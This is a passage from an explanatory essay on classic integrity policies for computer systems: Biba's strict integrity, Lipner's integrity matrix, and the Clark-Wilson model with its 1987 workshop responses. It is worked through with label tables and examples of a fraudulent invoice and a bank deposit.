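The drawback is that programs can't read many of the system's objects. Biba thinks the policy suits an installation with several subsystems that need different degrees of protection and share data and programs across levels. He adds in a footnote that the benefit is greatest when the shared objects are spread over several levels. If all shared objects are at the highest level by convention, the rule against reading down never blocks anyone from reading them, and ordinary lists of permitted users may protect them well enough.

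The policy also constrains where people can keep their files. In Multics, a file's full name includes the names of all the directories above it, so someone who can change one of those names can make a program open a different file from the one the program's author intended. Biba therefore requires every directory to have an integrity level at least as high as anything inside it. The company could keep a Low folder of invoices inside a High accounts directory, but not the High list of payments inside a Low directory.

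Where these constraints are too cumbersome, Biba would accept the ring policy. It gives programmers much more freedom and still stops Low subjects from writing directly to High objects. But Biba says it gives no effective protection against indirect threats, because nobody can guarantee how checks outside the kernel will behave. He compares this to removing the ban on writing down from the secrecy rules, a ban that ADEPT-50 lacked.

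He also describes weaker choices. If even the ring policy is too restrictive, a system can use the version of the secrecy rules that lets subjects write only at their own secrecy level, although this fails for the transport routes. In a benign setting where no enforcement is practical, a system can still use the audit policy.

Purdue University compares the policies by what each assumes about its subjects, which helps to explain Biba's order of preference. Under the ring policy, a subject must turn input of any quality into output fit for its own level, while under strict integrity it only needs to produce good output from good input. The strict integrity assumption is much easier to justify, because the payment program only has to copy and add correctly. Under the ring policy, it must also detect every false invoice.

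### Secrecy and integrity in one order

A military system needs both kinds of protection, so each subject and object gets a secrecy level and an integrity level. Biba combines the two into an *access level*, a pair *(sl, il)*, and compares pairs as follows:

(*sl*, *il*) ≤ (*sl′*, *il′*) if and only if *sl ≤ sl′* and *il′ ≤ il*.

The integrity part runs backwards. One access level is below another if it is at or below it in secrecy and at or above it in integrity. With *al(x)* for the access level of *x*, the rules for both kinds of protection shrink to three:

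- *s* may observe *o* only if *al(o) ≤ al(s)*;
- *s* may modify *o* only if *al(s) ≤ al(o)*;
- *s₁* may invoke *s₂* only if *al(s₁) ≤ al(s₂)*.

These rules have exactly the same form as the secrecy rules. For observing, *al(o) ≤ al(s)* combines *sl(o) ≤ sl(s)*, which bans reading up in secrecy, with *il(s) ≤ il(o)*, which bans reading down in integrity. Biba's project already had a method for proving that a kernel enforced the secrecy rules. The method worked for any partial order with rules of this form, so it could also cover integrity.

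Access is allowed only if both sets of rules permit it. The table gives the result for every combination of comparable levels.

| | Object is more secret than subject | Same secrecy level | Object is less secret than subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Object has higher integrity than subject** | none | observe | observe |
| **Same integrity level** | modify | observe and modify | observe |
| **Object has lower integrity than subject** | modify | modify | none |

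A subject can both read and change an object only in the middle cell. If the levels in either pair cannot be compared, for instance because each has a compartment the other lacks, the subject gets no access.

The company's payment program can easily fall into the bottom right cell. It handles confidential bank details, so it may well run at a higher secrecy level than an invoice from outside, and it also has higher integrity. It then can't observe the invoice, because that would be reading down in integrity, and it can't modify the invoice, even to mark it as received, because that would be writing down in secrecy.

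The database of transport routes, with its low secrecy level and high integrity level, fits the scheme better. If its integrity level includes all the compartments, every program may observe it. A program that modifies it must have that top integrity level and run at the Unclassified secrecy level. Such a program cannot read a classified report of a closed bridge, so whoever maintains the routes has to work from unclassified sources.

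Using one label for both secrecy and integrity does not work. As Sandhu shows, the secrecy rules then let a subject read only at or below its level, while the integrity rules let it read only at or above. The rules for writing conflict in the same way. A subject can therefore read or write only at its own level, and no information moves between levels.

### One scheme with the order reversed

Biba calls strict integrity the "complement" or "dual" of the secrecy policy. Sandhu goes further and argues that Biba's model and Bell and LaPadula's are not fundamentally different. Both let information move in only one direction through a lattice of labels, upward in Bell and LaPadula's model and downward in Biba's, but "up" is only a convention for drawing the diagram. If one draws low integrity at the top and high integrity at the bottom, information in Biba's model also moves upward, and software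 built for the secrecy rules can enforce it with only the labels changed.

The same holds for a system with both kinds of label. Sandhu combines two secrecy levels with two integrity levels to make four labels, and reverses the integrity order so that they form a single lattice. High secrecy with low integrity is at the top, where a subject may read everything but write only at its own label. Low secrecy with high integrity is at the bottom, where a subject may write everything but read only at its own label. The other two labels are in between, and a subject at either can neither read nor write objects at the other. Ray (2018), in *Mandatory Access Control for Integrity*, teaches the same construction and also treats the two models as fundamentally equivalent.

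Strict integrity corresponds to the secrecy model in structure, but the read and write rules swap the kinds of attack they stop. In the secrecy model, the ban on reading up stops a direct attack, such as a person opening a secret file, and the ban on writing down stops an indirect one, such as a Trojan horse leaking what it has read. In strict integrity, the write rule stops the direct attack, such as a stranger's program overwriting the list of payments. The read rule stops the indirect one, in which the payment program itself records a number it got from a stranger. The ring policy gives up only the read rule, so it loses its protection against indirect threats.

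A more important difference, according to Purdue University, is that a program cannot leak a secret it has never read, but it can produce false information without reading anything. If a Secret program contains malicious code, the secrecy rules still keep it from passing Secret data to a lower level, except through covert channels. If the same code is in a High integrity program, it can invent an account number and write it into every High or Low file it has permission to change, without breaking Biba's rules.

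Sandhu's equivalence holds despite this objection, because it concerns where information may move between labels, and an invented number does not come from any lower object. But the objection does show that confidentiality and integrity labels differ in how much they require a program to be trusted. A system can safely run almost any program at the Secret level, since the label limits where the program may send what it reads. Before the system runs a program at High integrity, somebody needs a reason to believe that the program will behave well.

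### A guarantee only as good as the labels

In the MITRE report, Biba states that the protection holds only as far as people have given each subject and object the right integrity level. His theorem relates the labels to one another and is true whether or not they are right. In his account, strict integrity preserves the integrity of objects as defined by the people outside the system who assign the levels.

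Suppose an employee marks the stranger's invoice High, perhaps because a mistake in it could cost the company a large sum. The payment program may then observe the invoice and copy the false number into the list of payments. The theorem still holds, since the list's level is at or below the invoice's. Every program that reads the list can then carry the number into other High files, such as the company's accounts and its record of known suppliers. The monitor allows all these accesses because every subject and object is labelled High. If the number reaches the record of suppliers, the payment program will find a match when it checks a second invoice from the same fraudster against that record.

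## Lipner's integrity matrix of 1982

Biba took people's integrity levels from their government security clearances, which most businesses don't have. In *Non-Discretionary Controls for Commercial Applications* (1982), Lipner, who worked for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation, asked whether the military's mandatory controls could still serve a business. He thought the lattice model had achieved "reasonable success" on several computers that held classified information, including Multics. By this he meant that people accepted the systems and could do useful work without the controls getting unduly in the way.

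The name "integrity matrix" probably came later. Mayfield, Roskos and colleagues call it the "Lipner implementation" in *Integrity in Automated Information Systems* (1991), a survey for the National Computer Security Center, and Sandhu calls it "Lipner's composite model". Matt Bishop's textbook *Computer Security* has a section headed "Lipner's Integrity Matrix Model". The labels in the tables below come from the University of Illinois slides, which are based on Bishop's own slides and are the fullest secondary account. Young, in *Lipner's Model*, gives different labels for two groups of staff.

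### Five requirements from business practice

Lipner surveyed auditors and security officers, according to Mayfield and colleagues. He found that commercial users generally don't write their own programs, and that commercial developers don't use the programs they write. He set out five requirements, which UC Davis' *ECS 235A, Computer and Information Security* (2025) still teaches. In these requirements, "production" means the live work of the business.

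1. Users do not write their own programs. They use existing production programs and databases.
2. Programmers develop and test programs on a non-production system. If they need real data, they get it through a special process and use it only on the development system.
3. Installing a program from the development system on the production system requires a special process.
4. Somebody must control and audit that process.
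5. Managers and auditors must have access to the state of the system and to its logs.

In the company that pays its suppliers by computer, the programmer who maintains the payment program might add a line that sends occasional payments to his own account. Under these requirements he can write the line, but it can't act on the real list of payments until somebody else installs the program. The installation leaves a record that an auditor can read.

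Kantarcioglu's University of Texas at Dallas slides, *Integrity Policies*, draw three principles from the requirements. *Separation of duty* means that if a critical task takes two or more steps, at least two different subjects should perform them. *Separation of function* keeps different kinds of work on different sets of data, so a developer who needs realistic data may get a copy without the sensitive details. *Auditing* means working out from records what happened and who did it.

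Mayfield and colleagues point out that a clerk who enters payments and a programmer belong at the same level but completely apart. Ranks can't express that separation, so Lipner gave almost everybody the same rank and used categories to divide the work.

### The design with secrecy labels alone

Lipner first tried to meet the requirements using only Bell and LaPadula's secrecy labels. There are two ranks. *Audit Manager* (AM) is for auditing and system management, and *System Low* (SL), below it, is for everything else. The University of Illinois lists five categories, while Mayfield and colleagues count four:

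- D, application programs under development;
- PC, production code;
- PD, production data;
- SD, system programs under development;
- T, software tools, for instance a compiler.

The symbol ∅ in the tables stands for the empty set, a label without categories.

| Staff | Secrecy label |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | (SL, {PC, PD}) |
| Application developers | (SL, {D, T}) |
| System programmers | (SL, {SD, T}) |
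| System managers and auditors | (AM, {D, PC, PD, SD, T}) |
| System controllers | (SL, {D, PC, PD, SD, T}), with a privilege to downgrade |

| Objects | Secrecy label |
|---|---|
| Development code and test data | (SL, {D, T}) |
| Production code | (SL, {PC}) |
| Production data | (SL, {PC, PD}) |
| Software tools | (SL, {T}) |
| System programs | (SL, ∅) |
| System programs under modification | (SL, {SD, T}) |
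| System and application logs | (AM, {appropriate categories}) |

An ordinary user's label dominates that of production code, so the user may read the code and therefore run it, but may not change it, because that would be writing down. Production data have the same label as the user, so the user may both read and change them. A rule meant to stop leaks thus also protects programs from alteration, provided that each program has a lower label than the users who might alter it.

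Lipner's labels share a weakness with the reserved low secrecy level that Biba had considered for his transport routes. The military scheme lets people log in below their clearance, so a clerk who logged in with only the category PC would have the same label as production code and could rewrite it. The labels for staff therefore have to be the ones at which their programs run, rather than upper limits.

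With that condition, the labels meet the five requirements. Users lack the category T, so they can't run a compiler. Developers lack PD, so they can't reach live data unless a system controller relabels some for their use. Installing a program means changing its label from {D, T} to {PC}. Only the controllers can do this, and somebody must audit each change. The logs are at the AM rank, so programs at SL can add entries by writing up, but only managers and auditors can read them.

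Suppose a crash leaves the company's list of payments inconsistent, with one invoice marked as paid but no matching payment. The developer who knows the payment program best could write a program to repair the list, but has no access to the production data. Adding categories to the developer's label would not help, because no label lets a subject both use the software tools and modify production data. Using the tools requires T, but a subject with any category other than PC and PD would be writing down if it modified production data.

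The system controllers could use their exemption to make the repair, but routine repairs would then fall to the people with the widest powers. Mayfield and colleagues already object that this design creates an all-powerful "system manager" who could manipulate the system at will. Under the University of Illinois labels, that objection fits the controllers better, because the system managers can read everything but the ban on writing to lower levels keeps them from changing anything at the SL rank.

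### The design with integrity labels added

Lipner's other design combines secrecy labels with Biba's strict integrity policy. It has three integrity classes. *System Program* (ISP) is the highest and protects system software. *Operational* (IO) covers production programs and development tools. *System Low* (ISL) is the lowest, and users get it when they log in. Two integrity categories, development (ID) and production (IP), keep the two environments separate.

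The secrecy ranks stay the same, but the secrecy categories are reduced to three: production (SP), development (SD) and system development (SSD). In the secrecy-only design, SD stood for system development. Production code and production data can now share a secrecy category because their integrity classes differ. Software tools no longer need a secrecy category.

| Staff | Integrity label | Secrecy label |
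|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | (ISL, {IP}) | (SL, {SP}) |
| Repair | (ISL, {IP}) | (SL, {SP}) |
| Application developers | (ISL, {ID}) | (SL, {SD}) |
| System programmers | (ISL, {ID}) | (SL, {SSD}) |
| System managers and auditors | (ISL, ∅) | (AM, {SP, SD, SSD}) |
| System controllers | (ISP, {IP, ID}) | (SL, {SP, SD, SSD}), with a privilege to downgrade |

| Objects | Integrity label | Secrecy label |
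|---|---|---|
| Production code | (IO, {IP}) | (SL, {SP}) |
| Production data | (ISL, {IP}) | (SL, {SP}) |
| Repair | (ISL, {IP}) | (SL, {SP}) |
| Development code and test data | (ISL, {ID}) | (SL, {SD}) |
| System programs under modification | (ISL, {ID}) | (SL, {SSD}) |
| Software tools | (IO, {ID}) | (SL, ∅) |
| System programs | (ISP, {IP, ID}) | (SL, ∅) |
| System and application logs | (ISL, ∅) | (AM, {appropriate categories}) |

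The clerk who logs in with fewer secrecy categories can no longer modify production code. Whatever the session's secrecy label, its integrity class is ISL, which is lower than the code's class, IO.

### Five accesses worked through

A subject can observe an object only if the subject's secrecy label dominates the object's and the object's integrity label dominates the subject's. It can modify the object only if the same conditions hold with the two labels swapped in each.

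1. **A user and production code.** The secrecy labels are equal, so they permit both kinds of access. The code's integrity label (IO, {IP}) dominates the user's (ISL, {IP}), so the user may observe the code but not modify it. A clerk can run the payment program and can't rewrite it.
2. **A user and production data.** Both labels are the same on each side. The clerk may read the list of payments and change it.
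3. **A user and software tools.** The secrecy labels would let the user observe the tools. Integrity forbids it, because the user's label includes IP and the tools' label has only ID. Modifying them would be writing down in secrecy and writing up in integrity. The clerk has no access to the compiler.
4. **A developer and production data.** Neither secrecy label dominates the other, since one has SD and the other SP. The integrity labels can't be compared either. The developer may neither read the list of payments nor change it.
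5. **An auditor and the logs.** The auditor's secrecy label has the AM rank and all three categories, so it dominates the logs' label whichever categories they have. The integrity labels are both (ISL, ∅). The auditor may read the logs.

The fifth result depends on which table one uses. Young gives managers and auditors the integrity label (ISL, {IP, ID}) and gives the logs (ISL, ∅). An auditor with that label could read the logs only if the logs' label included both IP and ID, and it includes neither, which breaks Lipner's fifth requirement. The auditor could not read production data or development code either, only the system programs. The University of Illinois label works, so it is probably the right one.

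Under strict integrity, a subject with the lowest integrity label can read everything and change almost nothing. Auditors get this label because their job requires that access, not because they are considered less honest.

Applying both sets of rules to every pair of labels gives all the permitted accesses. The table treats the logs as having all three secrecy categories and leaves out the controllers' special privilege.

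| Object | Users and repair | Application developers | System programmers | Managers and auditors | System controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development code and test data | none | observe, modify | none | observe | none |
| Production code | observe | none | none | observe | none |
| Production data | observe, modify | none | none | observe | none |
| Software tools | none | observe | observe | observe | none |
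| System programs | observe | observe | observe | observe | observe |
| System programs under modification | none | none | observe, modify | observe | none |
| Logs | modify | modify | modify | observe, modify | modify |

"Modify" in the last row must mean adding entries at the end. Under the labels alone, any clerk could overwrite the log without reading it, and an auditor could edit it. Lipner's logs are therefore append-only, a restriction that neither set of labels can impose.

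### Moving a program into production

No group of staff may modify production code under the ordinary rules. This protects the payment program, but the company will eventually need a new version. The developer's finished program has the labels (SL, {SD}) and (ISL, {ID}), which must change to (SL, {SP}) and (IO, {IP}) for production.

To copy the program from development to production, a subject *s* must observe the development version and modify the production version.

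- For secrecy, *s* needs the category SD to observe the first and may have no category except SP to modify the second.
- For integrity, *s* must be at the class ISL to observe the first and at IO or above to modify the second.

Either contradiction alone would rule the copy out. By Biba's theorem on information transfer paths, several programs working in relay can't manage it either.

Somebody therefore has to change the program's label. Young points out that neither Bell and LaPadula's model nor Biba's offers an obvious way to do this. Both normally assume *tranquility*, meaning that labels stay fixed once assigned, and Lipner had to relax this assumption. He gave the system controllers the power to change labels. The slides call it a privilege to "downgrade", a secrecy term for lowering a classification. Here, the secrecy label changes from SD to SP, which is neither higher nor lower, and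 the integrity label changes category and rises a class. In integrity terms, the step is an *endorsement*, the deliberate raising of a label after a check or an authorised decision.

The controllers need considerable privilege to do this. Their column in the table of accesses is nearly empty. They can't observe development code, because its integrity is lower than theirs, and they can't modify production code, because it has fewer secrecy categories. Sandhu mentions only that they may write down. On the University of Illinois labels, this would let them alter production code but not read the program they were about to install. They need either a further exemption to read down in integrity or an operation that changes a file's label without opening it, which would let them install a program they had not read.

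Young's labels for the controllers have another problem. He gives them the secrecy categories SP and SD but not SSD, so they could not observe a system program under modification. But they are the only staff with the ISP class, which the rules require of anyone who changes a system program. If the controllers also install system software, as they probably do, the longer list of categories is better.

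The labels don't show whether a controller's decision was sound. If the controller installs the payment program with the programmer's extra line still in it, the line becomes Operational code, and every clerk who runs the program runs the line. The remaining safeguards are separation of duty and the logs. A developer can write the program but not install it. A controller can install it and add to the logs but not read them, and an auditor can read the program and the logs but install nothing. To get the line into production unnoticed, the programmer would need a careless or dishonest controller and an auditor who did not check.

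Lipner's second requirement calls for a similar step in the other direction. When developers need real data for testing, someone has to change its labels from production to development. The integrity class stays at ISL and only the categories change. The main danger is that developers would see the suppliers' bank details, so the company might remove those first.

### Rules the labels could not express

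The repair entries solve the problem of the inconsistent list. A repair subject has the same labels as the list of payments, so it may read and correct the list. Developers still have no access under their own label. Repair is a separate job, and whoever does it works under production labels.

In the University of Illinois table, however, the repair *object* also has the labels of production data. If this object is the repair program, any clerk may modify it, and the next person to repair the list will run the modified version. Sandhu's diagram of the scheme gives repair code its own label, which is safer if that label prevents clerks from modifying the code.

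Ordinary data files present the same danger. A clerk may modify production data, and Biba treats running a file as observing it. If the labels were the only control, the clerk could type a program into a data file and then run it, contrary to the first requirement. Lipner therefore added a rule, which Sandhu reports, that production users may execute only production code.

The rule depends on the system being able to tell programs from data. Mayfield and colleagues believe that Lipner was the first to separate objects into these two kinds. The text in a language model's context is not separated this way. Data are always passive, whereas a program is passive while somebody edits it and active while it runs for a user. Because users change data through programs, a system has to control both which programs a person may run and which data those programs may change.

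Another rule is that no individual may be both an application programmer and a production user. Otherwise the programmer could add a hidden function in one session and exploit it in another, even with both sessions correctly labelled. Sandhu notes that the rule is easier to enforce if every person has exactly one identity on the system. Someone with two accounts in different names could hold both jobs without the system detecting it.

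### Sandhu's drawing of the scheme as one lattice

Lipner's scheme looks like two sets of rules at work side by side, but Sandhu fits it into a single secrecy lattice by reversing the integrity order, as he does for Biba's model in general. Three integrity classes, two integrity categories, two secrecy ranks and three secrecy categories allow

3 × 2² × 2 × 2³ = 192

different labels. Lipner uses nine of them, by Sandhu's count. (The University of Illinois tables contain only eight, because repair code has no separate label there.)

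Information moves upward in the drawing. System programs are at the bottom, with the highest integrity and the lowest secrecy, so everybody may read them. The audit trail is at the top. Every subject may add to it, but only the system managers may read it. On the University of Illinois labels, two branches lead from bottom to top. In one, software tools are below the two kinds of code under development and the programmers who write it. In the other, production code is below production data and the clerks who use them. Nothing may cross between the branches, which keeps developers and users apart.

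The system controllers are on neither branch of the lattice. Only system programs are below them and only the audit trail is above them, so the ordinary rules don't let them move a program from development into production. Their privilege to do so is an exception to the lattice. Sandhu concludes that additional constraints and relaxations of this kind appear to be necessary for Lipner's intended application.

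### What Lipner took from Biba and what he added

Lipner adopted Biba's strict integrity policy, including the ban on reading down, and his labels, which consist of a rank and a set of categories. But Lipner based people's labels on their jobs rather than their security clearances. A company knows who its clerks and programmers are, so it can assign these labels without judging anyone's character, except perhaps the controllers'.

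Mayfield and colleagues credit Lipner as the first to suggest that categories matter more for integrity than ranks. In his combined design, the ranks mainly keep people from changing programs, and the categories separate development from production. Unlike Biba's strict integrity, the design makes raising an integrity label a regular business procedure, with a named group to carry it out and another to audit it.

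Their criticisms are mostly about how coarse the controls are. Lipner's labels apply to types of user and types of file, so they can't distinguish one clerk from another or tie a program to the data it is meant to change. Suppose the company runs its payroll on the same machine. The payroll and payment programs are both production code, and their records are both production data, so the labels don't prevent a clerk from using the payroll program on the list of payments. The company could create a category for each application, but the number of labels would soon grow.

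Mayfield and colleagues also expect the combined design to be hard to administer, because the two kinds of label affect one another. If an administrator raises a user's integrity label to let them change more files, the user may no longer be able to read the files they need.

Young calls the result "acceptable but not entirely intuitive" and wonders whether an entirely new approach would be better. Clark and Wilson argued in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) that a lattice is not sufficient for integrity. In *A New Mandatory Security Policy Combining Secrecy and Integrity* (2000), Karger, Austel and Toll of IBM proposed a model intended to combine secrecy with commercial integrity better than earlier models based on Bell and LaPadula and Biba.

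Lipner's five requirements cover the company's own staff and programs, not the truth of data from outside. To pay the stranger's invoice, a clerk runs the payment program, which has to read the invoice and then change the list of payments. The clerk's integrity label is (ISL, {IP}), so the program can read the invoice only if the invoice's label includes the category IP. If the company labels it (ISL, ∅), nobody in the payments office can open it. If the company labels it as production data, it has the same label as the list, and the program may copy the false account number into the list without breaking any rule. Production data are in the lowest integrity class because clerks have to change them every day, so no lower class is left for data that the company has reason to distrust.

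## Clark and Wilson in 1987: how untrusted input may be accepted

If the company's payment program could never read a stranger's invoice, the company could never take on a new supplier. Strict integrity has no rule for endorsing everyday input, and neither does Lipner's scheme, which reserves endorsement for a few privileged controllers. Biba addressed parts of this problem in and around the kernel. In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, made endorsement part of their model's ordinary rules.

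### Biba's checks at the edge of the kernel

The Multics kernel has to accept values even from the least trusted programs. The MITRE report requires two checks. First, the kernel may read its input only from places the caller may observe, and may put its results only in places the caller may modify. Second, each value must be one that the specification of the kernel function allows.

The check on places stops a program from using the kernel's privileges to write where the program itself may not. Suppose a Low program calls the kernel to get the time of day and gives an address inside the High list of payments as the place for the answer. The kernel can write there, so without the check it would overwrite part of the list.

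The timing of the checks also matters. A program might request a copy of ten lines, then change the number to ten thousand after the kernel has approved it. Biba's kernel prevents this by copying the value on entry, so it needs to check only the copy, and only once. Without the copy, the kernel would have to check the value at every use.

This is in effect endorsement on a small scale, since a value from the least trusted program may enter the most trusted one after a check. The check works because the specification defines the acceptable values and people verify the kernel's code. Biba did not have the same confidence in checks in ordinary programs.

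### Keys for privileged processes

An appendix to the MITRE report covers *trusted processes*, which run outside the kernel but need privileges that the ordinary rules deny. Biba's examples include the manager of the print queue, the security officer's facility and the system's root process, which may need to create processes at any secrecy level. Most often, such a process needs an exemption from the ban on writing to a lower secrecy level.

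A general exemption would give each process more power than its job requires. Biba therefore sorts the kernel's special operations into groups and gives each group a *capability*, which works like a key. Write *caps(s)* for the keys that subject *s* holds, and *ocaps*, *mcaps* and *icaps* for the keys that a target requires for observing, modifying and invoking:

- *s* may observe *o* only if *ocaps(o) ⊆ caps(s)*;
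- *s* may modify *o* only if *mcaps(o) ⊆ caps(s)*;
- *s₁* may invoke *s₂* only if *icaps(s₂) ⊆ caps(s₁)*.

The print manager can then hold the key for its own special operations without holding the key for creating processes. A company could use the same method to let only one input program raise integrity labels, although Biba's appendix does not propose this. That program could hold the key and still fail to check a particular invoice properly.

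### Why Clark and Wilson thought a lattice insufficient

Clark and Wilson presented their paper in April 1987. Thirty-eight researchers, system designers and security managers, including Lipner, met near Boston that October to examine it. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) contains the workshop groups' findings, several papers and a response by Clark and Wilson.

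Clark and Wilson based their model on a study of commercial practice. One such practice is the *well-formed transaction*, a procedure that changes data only in ways that keep them consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a clerk who records a payment to a supplier reduces both the company's cash and its debt to the supplier by the same amount. The clerk must make both entries or neither.

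The other practice is separation of duty. In purchasing, one person requests the goods, another places the order, a third records the delivery, and a fourth authorises payment. An employee who wants the company to pay for goods that never arrived therefore needs accomplices.

In a lattice, a subject whose label permits it to modify data may change that data in any way. A business needs narrower permissions that let a particular clerk use a particular program to change particular data. Clark and Wilson therefore based access on triples of user, program and data. They also claimed that integrity needs different mechanisms from those that control disclosure.

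Clark and Wilson objected that, under Biba, only a security officer or a trusted process could turn low-integrity data into high-integrity data. Data entry is the most common use of a business system, so they thought it should not depend on an exception to the rules. They credited Lipner with recognising that only approved production programs should change live data, but thought the lattice gave him no way to attach lists of users to programs and data separately.

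### The nine rules

Clark and Wilson divide data into two kinds. *Constrained data items* are those whose integrity the system must protect, such as account balances. *Unconstrained data items* are everything else, including new input that nobody has checked. A *transformation procedure* is a program that carries out a well-formed transaction on constrained data. An *integrity verification procedure* checks whether the constrained data are in a valid state, as an accountant does when balancing the books.

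People have to establish that the certification rules, C1 to C5, hold. The system applies the enforcement rules, E1 to E4, each time somebody uses it.

| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| C1 | The verification procedures must properly confirm that all constrained data are valid at the time of the check. |
| C2 | Each transformation procedure must take constrained data from one valid state to another. The certifier lists the data that it may change. |
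| C3 | The permissions that users receive must separate duties. |
| C4 | Each transformation procedure must write enough information to an append-only log for somebody to reconstruct the operation. |
| C5 | A transformation procedure that takes unconstrained data must perform a valid transformation, or none, for every possible value. |
| E1 | Only transformation procedures may change constrained data, and each may change only the data on its list. |
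| E2 | A user may run a transformation procedure only on the data that the system's list of triples names for that user and procedure. |
| E3 | The system must authenticate every user who tries to run a transformation procedure. |
| E4 | Only the person who certifies a procedure may change its permissions, and that person may not run it. |

Clark and Wilson used "certify" to mean gaining confidence in a program by any method that suited the circumstances, such as testing or inspection. They wanted to rely on enforcement by the system as much as possible, because certification is usually harder.

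The argument for the rules is an induction. A verification procedure confirms that the data are valid at the start, and every transformation procedure keeps valid data valid. Nothing else can change the data, so they are still valid after any number of transactions. The argument would fail if a procedure could copy outside input unchecked into the constrained data, which rule C5 is meant to prevent.

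### A deposit typed at a keyboard

Suppose a customer hands a bank teller $200 in cash, and the teller types an account number and the amount. The typed characters are unconstrained data. The customer's balance and the record of cash in the drawer are constrained. A deposit procedure could meet the rules as follows:

1. The system authenticates the teller (E3) and confirms that the teller may run this procedure on these records (E2).
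2. The procedure checks that the account number has eight digits and belongs to an open account.
3. It checks that the amount is a positive sum in dollars and cents, below a fixed limit.
4. If either check fails, it changes nothing and asks the teller to start again.
5. If both succeed, it adds $200 to the customer's balance and $200 to the record of cash. It makes both changes or neither.
6. It writes the teller's name, the time, the account and the amount to the log (C4).

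C5 is hard to satisfy because it covers "every possible value". The teller may type letters, a negative amount, ten thousand digits or nothing. A procedure that handled every ordinary deposit correctly but accepted a negative amount would violate C5, because a teller could use it to take money out of an account while recording a deposit.

Nobody can test every possible input, because eight-digit account numbers and amounts up to $99,999.99 already allow 10¹⁵ combinations, not counting malformed entries. But the certifier can take one field at a time, define what it may contain, and confirm that the procedure rejects everything else. This is feasible because each field has a short, fixed form. It is much less clear that any check on free text could meet the rule.

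Even a procedure that satisfies C5 can accept a false value. If the teller types $2,000 instead of $200, the amount passes the check and the books still balance, because both entries are wrong by the same sum. Somebody has to count the cash to find the mistake. In their response to the workshop, printed in Katzke and Ruthberg, Clark and Wilson accept that a verification procedure must compare the data with the outside world as well as with one another. Bank auditors do this when they ask customers to confirm their balances.

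### An IBM system that already worked this way

Katzke and Ruthberg include a paper by William Murray, a colleague of Wilson's, on IBM's Advanced Administrative System. IBM began the system in 1966, and by the time of the workshop it served tens of thousands of people, mainly in sales and marketing, and processed hundreds of thousands of transactions a day. Murray argues that it met all nine of Clark and Wilson's rules.

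Its procedures checked input in three ways. They compared each field with the expected format and with existing records, so that an old account number, for instance, had to be on file. They also turned codes back into words. When a user typed a customer number, the screen could show the customer's name and address for the user to confirm. Finally, they displayed a summary of the whole transaction and changed the database only after the user confirmed it.

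The summary would give the bank teller another chance to notice the extra zero. It would not stop a teller who meant to enter a false amount, or help a clerk who copied a false account number from a letter and believed it was correct. In the company's case, a check against the record of known suppliers would reject the invoice. Someone would then have to investigate the stranger and add the new supplier, and separation of duty requires that this not be the clerk who makes the payment.

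IBM also found that people could not keep duties separate without the system's help. An early audit showed that many users had combinations of permissions that broke good practice. As the number of transaction types grew, no manager could be expected to know all the conflicts. IBM built a "conflict matrix", in which the owner of each transaction type listed the other types that the same person should not have. IBM first meant the matrix only to advise managers, but later audits still found too many exceptions, so the system began to refuse these combinations unless a senior administrator allowed them. Murray concludes that the system can and must enforce C3, which Clark and Wilson had left to human certifiers.

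### Who may raise a label

Clark and Wilson's two kinds of data serve much the same purpose as labels in a lattice, though they are not lattice labels themselves. In a summary for Katzke and Ruthberg, Donn Parker and Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI International compare them to a Biba policy with two levels, in which a trusted program raises data from the low level to the high one. Treating the two kinds as levels lets us compare Clark and Wilson's model with the earlier schemes.

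| | Who may raise a label | What people certify | What the system must log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biba's strict integrity | Nobody under the policy itself, though the kernel may accept single values after checking them | The kernel, and the initial behaviour of each subsystem | Nothing, unless the installation adds the audit policy |
| Lipner | The system controllers, one object at a time | Each program, before a controller installs it | Installations and other activity that auditors need to review |
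| Clark and Wilson | A certified procedure, whenever an authorised user runs it | Each procedure, the data it may change and the separation of duties | Every run of a procedure, in enough detail to reconstruct it |

Lipner's controllers decide on every program they install, whereas Clark and Wilson's certifier decides once about the deposit procedure, which may then endorse thousands of deposits a day without another human decision. This makes endorsement practical for ordinary input, but one overlooked case can let in any number of bad values.

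The workshop's group on auditing noticed that a new program is itself unconstrained data until somebody approves it. A certified installation procedure could therefore do the job that Lipner needed controllers for. The group also proposed a shorter wording of C5, under which unconstrained data may become constrained only through a valid procedure. This wording makes clear that data cannot become constrained any other way, but it omits the phrase about every possible value, which the certifier could use to know what to look for.

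### The defence of lattices

Theodore Lee of Trusted Information Systems and William Shockley of Gemini Computers, which sold a lattice-based kernel, replied that systems designed around a lattice could enforce the new rules. Katzke and Ruthberg reprint both replies.

Lee uses only categories, because he sees no use for ranks here. He gives each subject *S* two sets of categories. The set *v-min(S)* states what the label of its input must contain, and *a-max(S)* states which categories of data it may write:

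- *S* may modify *O* only if *label(O) ⊆ a-max(S)*;
- *S* may observe *O* only if *v-min(S) ⊆ label(O)* or *a-max(S) ⊆ label(O)*.

If the two sets are equal, these are Biba's strict integrity rules. If they differ, the subject is *partially trusted* and can read data that the strict rules would forbid. The bank's deposit procedure could have *v-min* = {Teller} and *a-max* = {Ledger}. It may read what a teller types, which has the label {Teller}, and may read and modify the ledger. The teller's other programs have only the category Teller, so they cannot modify the ledger. A message from a stranger has no category, so the deposit procedure cannot read it.

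Under this scheme, an input's label depends on who entered it. If a teller copies a false account number from a stranger's letter, the number gets the label {Teller} and the procedure may read it. The bank still depends on the procedure's own checks and on the teller's care.

Shockley gives every constrained item its own category. The label of a transformation procedure contains the categories of all the items it is certified to change, so the label also serves as the record of its certification. He calls a program that validates low-integrity data and copies them to a high-integrity store an "integrity upgrade". But he concedes that a lattice cannot express the differences between individual users that E2 requires, or the separation of certifiers from users, so additional controls have to enforce both.

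Lee and Shockley make a good case that the same underlying mechanism can serve both secrecy and integrity, which weakens Clark and Wilson's claim that the two need different mechanisms. They do less to weaken the claim that a lattice is insufficient, because a partially trusted subject is exempt from Biba's ban on reading down, and his theorem about information transfer paths no longer holds for a path through that subject. The soundness of the ledger then depends on the person who certified the deposit procedure.

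The workshop's group on granularity accepted that Lee's construction would probably work. But it found that forcing the rules into Biba's framework was "not particularly useful or enlightening", and it wanted a model that matched its purpose more closely. Clark and Wilson no longer wanted the contrast between military and commercial practice to be a central issue, and they hoped a single system could serve both.

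### Doubts about certification

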